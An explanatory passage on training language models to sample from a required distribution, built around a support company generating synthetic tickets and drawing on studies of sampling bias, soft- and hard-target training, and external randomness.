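An ordinary classifier may be the better choice for a company with plenty of reliable labels and a stable list of options. Rafe and Das tested a classifier with fewer than half a billion parameters, trained separately on each task. It was right on 79.3% of the workflow questions and 95.3% of the requests with 150 categories, while Jev was right on 73.2% and 91.3%. Decision models are more useful when labels are scarce or the options change too often to retrain a classifier, though the company still needs some labelled tickets to check the probabilities.

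## Training a model to sample from a required distribution

The support company wants to test its triage software on invented tickets before using it on real ones. It asks a language model to write 1,000 of them, of which half should be about billing, 30% about outages and 20% about security breaches. Only the proportions across the whole set can be right or wrong, not any single ticket. In this second sense of calibration, a model is calibrated if its samples follow a target distribution set in advance. Researchers who use models to simulate customers or voters also need this kind of calibration.

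The model must give tickets about security breaches a total probability of 0.2 for them to make up about 20% of the output when the company sends the same prompt 1,000 times.

### How models sample without training

Current models are bad at sampling from a required distribution. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-14B answered "Wednesday" about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. Gemma 3 27B named one of the same four cities 74% of the time when asked for a random city.

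Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, tested whether the LLaMA models could sample uniform random numbers and sentences from a small grammar with stated probabilities. Only the two largest models came close to the target distribution, and only for the numbers and after seeing at least one example. An instruction-tuned version of the smallest model produced more valid outputs than the original, but their distribution was further from the target.

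Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. They asked for a random digit from 0 to 9 and read the token probabilities directly. Qwen3-8B assigned a probability of 66% to a single digit, while its base model assigned every digit between 5% and 14%. Training that rewards each response separately would explain the difference, because it doesn't penalize a model for answering "Wednesday" every time it is asked for a random weekday.

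Gu and colleagues also show how this can do harm. They told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the inspection rates will attack the server that the guard inspects least often. This attack would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against the Gemini models, compared with 75% against a perfectly random guard. In other tests, the models failed to sample from the target distribution even when their written reasoning described it correctly.

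A single output cannot show whether a model samples from the required distribution. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) contains 448 sampling tasks, and a model passes a task if a statistical test cannot tell its answers from true random draws. With two answers per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.8% of the tasks. With 100 answers per task, it passed 4.7%, GPT-5.4 passed 15.2%, and the best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed 32.6%, even though the test rejected only very clear mismatches. Letting four of the models reason first raised their scores by 0 to 3.5 percentage points.

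### From whole answers to next-token targets

Baldelli and colleagues asked whether training could fix this. They gave the model a mathematical distribution and its parameters, and asked for one random number from it. The target distribution covers whole answers, but the model generates one token at a time, so training needs a target for each token.

Suppose the company wants invented repair times, in hours, with these probabilities: 3 with 0.4, 12 with 0.3, 15 with 0.2 and 1 with 0.1. If each digit is a token, the answers form a prefix tree, in which answers that start the same way share a branch:

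```
start
├── 1          0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.60
│   ├── end    0.1 / 0.6       = 0.17
│   ├── 2      0.3 / 0.6       = 0.50
│   └── 5      0.2 / 0.6       = 0.33
└── 3          0.40
    └── end    1
```

Each token's target probability is the total probability of the answers that match the text so far and continue with that token, divided by the total probability of all the answers that match the text so far. The first token should therefore be "1" with probability 0.6, even though the answer 1 itself has a probability of only 0.1. A model that follows the tree writes 12 with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, as required. A schema mask shows only which branches exist, while the tree also records the total probability of the answers on each branch.

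Baldelli and colleagues call training on these numbers the soft-target method. The software draws an answer from the target, say 12, and follows its path through the tree. At the start, after "1" and after "12", it measures the KL divergence between the tree's probabilities and the model's. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.9 and "3" a probability of 0.1 at the start, the divergence there is

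```
0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) = 0.31
```

Training lowers the average of these divergences, which is zero only when the model matches the tree.

The hard-target method draws answers from the target distribution, without using the tree, and trains the model to write them with the ordinary log loss. In the example, 40% of the drawn answers start with "3". Averaged over many draws, with every token counted equally, the loss is lowest when the model gives "3" a probability of 0.4, because the log score is proper. Both methods therefore train the model toward the same distribution, but the hard-target method needs more examples because each one gives the model only one draw instead of the exact probabilities in a soft-target example.

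A continuous distribution has infinitely many possible answers, so Baldelli and colleagues divide its range into at most 1,001 values for the first method and 16,384 for the second, each with one fixed spelling. They add the probability of more extreme values to the two end values, which distorts distributions with long tails.

### Results on new distributions

They trained 12 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The 1,988 training prompts covered 24 kinds of distribution, and training changed only an adapter. Training typically took about two minutes on four graphics processors with soft targets and about 18 minutes with hard targets.

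The main test used 12 kinds of distribution that were absent from training. Some resembled the training distributions, but one had four separate peaks, and no training distribution had more than one peak inside its range. A second test used the 24 kinds from training with new parameters. For each prompt, Baldelli and colleagues drew 1,000 answers and measured their Wasserstein distance from the target, which is the average distance the answers would have to move to match it. If four repair times should be 1, 2, 4 and 9 hours and the model gives 2, 2, 3 and 3, the sorted answers are off by 1, 0, 1 and 6 hours, so the distance is 2 hours. To compare distributions with different scales, the researchers divided the distance by the width of the target's middle 90%.

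On this scale, a model that always answered with the middle value of a normal distribution would score 0.24. A perfect sampler would score around 0.01 on a uniform distribution, because of chance. The table shows the median score across the kinds of distribution for five of the 12 models.

| Model | Original (new kinds) | Soft (new kinds) | Hard (new kinds) | Original (new parameters) | Soft (new parameters) | Hard (new parameters) |
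|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.356 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 0.362 | 0.287 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.053 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.120 | 0.265 | 0.083 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.168 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 1.166 | 0.233 | 0.114 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 | 0.773 | 0.064 | 0.048 |

The error fell for nearly every model, by a median factor of two to four. Before training, even Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B did no better on a normal distribution than if they had always given the same answer. After training they were much better, though still far from perfect. The original Llama model's very high Wasserstein distances come from a few enormous numbers, to which the metric is sensitive. The original GPT-OSS-20B once wrote a 32-digit number where the target was mostly 0, 1 or 2.

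The divergence from the tree's probabilities fell even more, by about a factor of ten. Some of that drop may only reflect the model learning to write five decimal places. The Wasserstein distance is better evidence because it depends only on the value of each number, not on how the model wrote it.

The gains held when Baldelli and colleagues reworded the training prompt in several ways, including one that gave the parameters as a JSON object, so the models had not simply memorised its wording. On token probabilities, every trained model did better with its worst wording than the original model did with its best. However, the models always wrote a bare number. The company would need to test whether the gains hold when the number is one field in a longer record, especially if it follows a free-text field that can influence it.

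The main comparison doesn't show which loss is better, because the hard-target method used about ten times as many updates. When Baldelli and colleagues trained four models with a similar number of updates for each method, the results were statistically indistinguishable. They didn't try the hard-target method with fewer updates, so it may not need as many as they used.

The training data seem to matter more than the loss. A 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues has the same optimum as the soft-target method, but trains on lists whose entries are all equally likely, such as dates and baby names. It improved three of four models on the new mathematical distributions, but left a divergence 2.7 to 5.7 times as large as the soft-target method did. On lists from Zhang and colleagues that neither method had trained on, each method did better on two of the four models.

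### Requests that state no distribution

A language model is rarely needed to sample from a distribution that a company can write as a formula, so training is more useful if it also makes answers to requests such as "name a random city" more varied. Baldelli and colleagues tested this with 102 such prompts, counting how many first tokens it took to cover 90% of the model's probability. For Qwen3-14B, the number rose from 3.5 to 536 after training with soft targets and to 194 with hard ones. The share of distinct answers among 100 responses to the same prompt rose from 11% to 49% with soft targets and to 36% with hard ones. Eight of the 12 models gave more varied answers after training, but the two Llama models and the smallest Qwen model gave less varied ones.

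More variety doesn't necessarily mean a better match to the target. For the random weekday, the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that went to its most common day fell from 80% to about 40%, still well above the 14% each day would get in an even split. For cities, there is no agreed target. Some of the new answers are also wrong. The share of Qwen3-14B's answers that appeared on Zhang and colleagues' lists fell from 80% to 65%. The lists for two of the six categories were incomplete, but Baldelli and colleagues consider the fall a real loss of accuracy in the other four.

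In the test most like the company's task, models wrote medical exam questions in a fixed format, with the right answer meant to be spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For Qwen3-14B, the total variation distance from an even split fell from 0.28 to 0.18 with soft targets and to 0.19 with hard targets. For GPT-OSS-20B, soft targets reduced the distance from 0.17 to 0.06, but the share of questions in the right format fell from 100% to 21%. A schema mask could force the format, but it would also change the probabilities, and nobody has measured the combined effect.

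### The loss in arithmetic

The clearest cost was in arithmetic. On 100 word problems from GSM8K, the average score over the 12 models fell from 0.645 to 0.529 with soft targets and 0.551 with hard ones. (The score is an estimate of performance on the full test.) The average hides large differences between models. Baldelli and colleagues report the share of correct answers for four of them:

| Model | Original | Soft | Hard |
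|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% | 2% | 3% |

The training examples contain a short number and no reasoning, and Baldelli and colleagues suggest that this makes some models give short answers to problems that need several steps. But scores on general knowledge and common sense rose slightly on average, and after soft-target training 11 of the 12 models predicted ordinary text at least as well as before. Because all the changes are in an adapter, the company could load it only for generating test tickets and use the original model for everything else.

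### Random numbers from outside the model

If the possible outcomes can be listed, the company doesn't need to train anything. Its own code can draw "outage" with probability 0.3 and then prompt the model to write a ticket about an outage. The model supplies only the wording, which can't be listed in advance. The proportions then differ from the target only by chance. If urgent tickets are more often about outages, the code should draw category and urgency together, using a table of how often each combination occurs.

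Making the draw in the company's code is safer than letting the model call a random number generator. Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a tool for running Python, and the models wrote sensible code that called a random function. But the tool seems to have reset the generator to the same starting point, or seed, on every run, so the results were the same each time. Telling the models to seed the generator from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction.

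The code can also put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and let the model convert it. With the company's proportions, numbers below 0.5 mean "billing", those from 0.5 to 0.8 mean "outage" and the rest mean "security breach", so 0.64 gives an outage. Models are good at this kind of calculation, which has one right answer. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test for uniform digits, and those with at least 8 billion passed one for a normal distribution. The bias returned when the model had to choose the random number itself.

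Seed-string prompting tries to get randomness from the model itself. In String Seed of Thought, which Misaki and Akiba proposed in 2025, the model writes a random-looking string, then works out its answer from it. A long string gives many small random choices, and a calculation that uses all of them can even out the bias in each. In Baldelli and colleagues' tests on six of the new kinds of distribution, this lowered Qwen3-14B's error from 0.246 to 0.164, compared with 0.085 after soft-target training. But only 60% of Qwen3-14B's outputs were valid, as were fewer than 8% of those from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Gemma 3 12B's error rose from 0.216 to 1.265. The method also needs a long written calculation for every sample. A later variant in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two seeds and fitted the target best in 24 of 25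 combinations of model and distribution.

Changing the temperature requires no training but works less well. At a temperature of 3, no original model gave valid numbers more than 30% of the time. Even when Baldelli and colleagues chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, 10 of the 12 original models did worse than both of their trained versions. A schema mask would block invalid tokens, but a very high temperature would then make all the permitted tokens about equally likely, which is right only if the target distribution is uniform.

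Gu and colleagues found that asking for many values in one response sometimes gave roughly the right overall proportions for uniform distributions, but the values could repeat in a cycle of ten.

### Matching a supplied target and matching the world

This training teaches a model to reproduce whatever distribution it is given, but doesn't make the model's beliefs more accurate. The hard-target method uses the same log score that developers use to train forecasts on real outcomes, but here the outcomes come from a random number generator that follows the formula in the prompt. If the company asks for 20% security breaches and the true share is 5%, a perfect sampler will produce 20%. Its Wasserstein distance from the target will be about zero, even though the test tickets misrepresent the company's customers.

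A model can also estimate a distribution accurately but sample from it badly. It might correctly give 30% as the share of customers with a certain complaint who cancel within a month, and then output "stays" for every customer it simulates. That is the best prediction for each customer, but a simulation of 1,000 of them would show no cancellations when there should be about 300. The company therefore has to decide before training whether it wants predictions or simulations.

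Baldelli and colleagues say they mean calibration to a target distribution, not calibration of a model's uncertainty about facts. Their tests of general knowledge measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the training made the probabilities the models assign to their factual answers more or less reliable.

### Joining the two senses

A simulation matches the world if the model has a correct belief about the outcomes and its samples follow that belief. We can measure the two errors separately. Suppose that 30% of customers with a certain complaint cancel, the model states a probability of 0.40, and 5% of its simulated customers cancel. Then

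```
error in the belief       |0.40 − 0.30| = 0.10
error in the sampling     |0.05 − 0.40| = 0.35
error in the simulation   |0.05 − 0.30| = 0.25
```

The simulation's error can't exceed the sum of the other two errors, so reducing both is enough to make the simulation accurate. But the two errors can partly offset each other, as they do here. If 30% of the simulated customers had cancelled, the simulation would have looked perfect even though the stated probability was wrong, and it might fail for other customers.

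Some of Abaskohi and colleagues' tasks require the model to work out a distribution before sampling from it. In one, an engineer inspects six components with given chances of failure, and the model has to supply a possible number of failures. Models did especially badly when they had to infer the distribution from a computer program. In all these tasks, the prompt contains enough information to calculate the right distribution, whereas the share of customers who cancel has to be observed.

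The company could handle the two steps separately by training or recalibrating the stated probability on real outcomes, then using it as the target for sampling. For a yes-or-no field, the company's own code can make the draw. For outcomes that nobody can list, the company could use the hard-target method with real data, because the method needs draws from the target but not its formula. Each past customer's record is one draw from the true distribution. With many such records, the training loss is lowest when the model's samples match what customers did, so the model learns the frequencies and the sampling together. Baldelli and colleagues trained only on mathematical targets, so how well this would work on a company's records is unknown.
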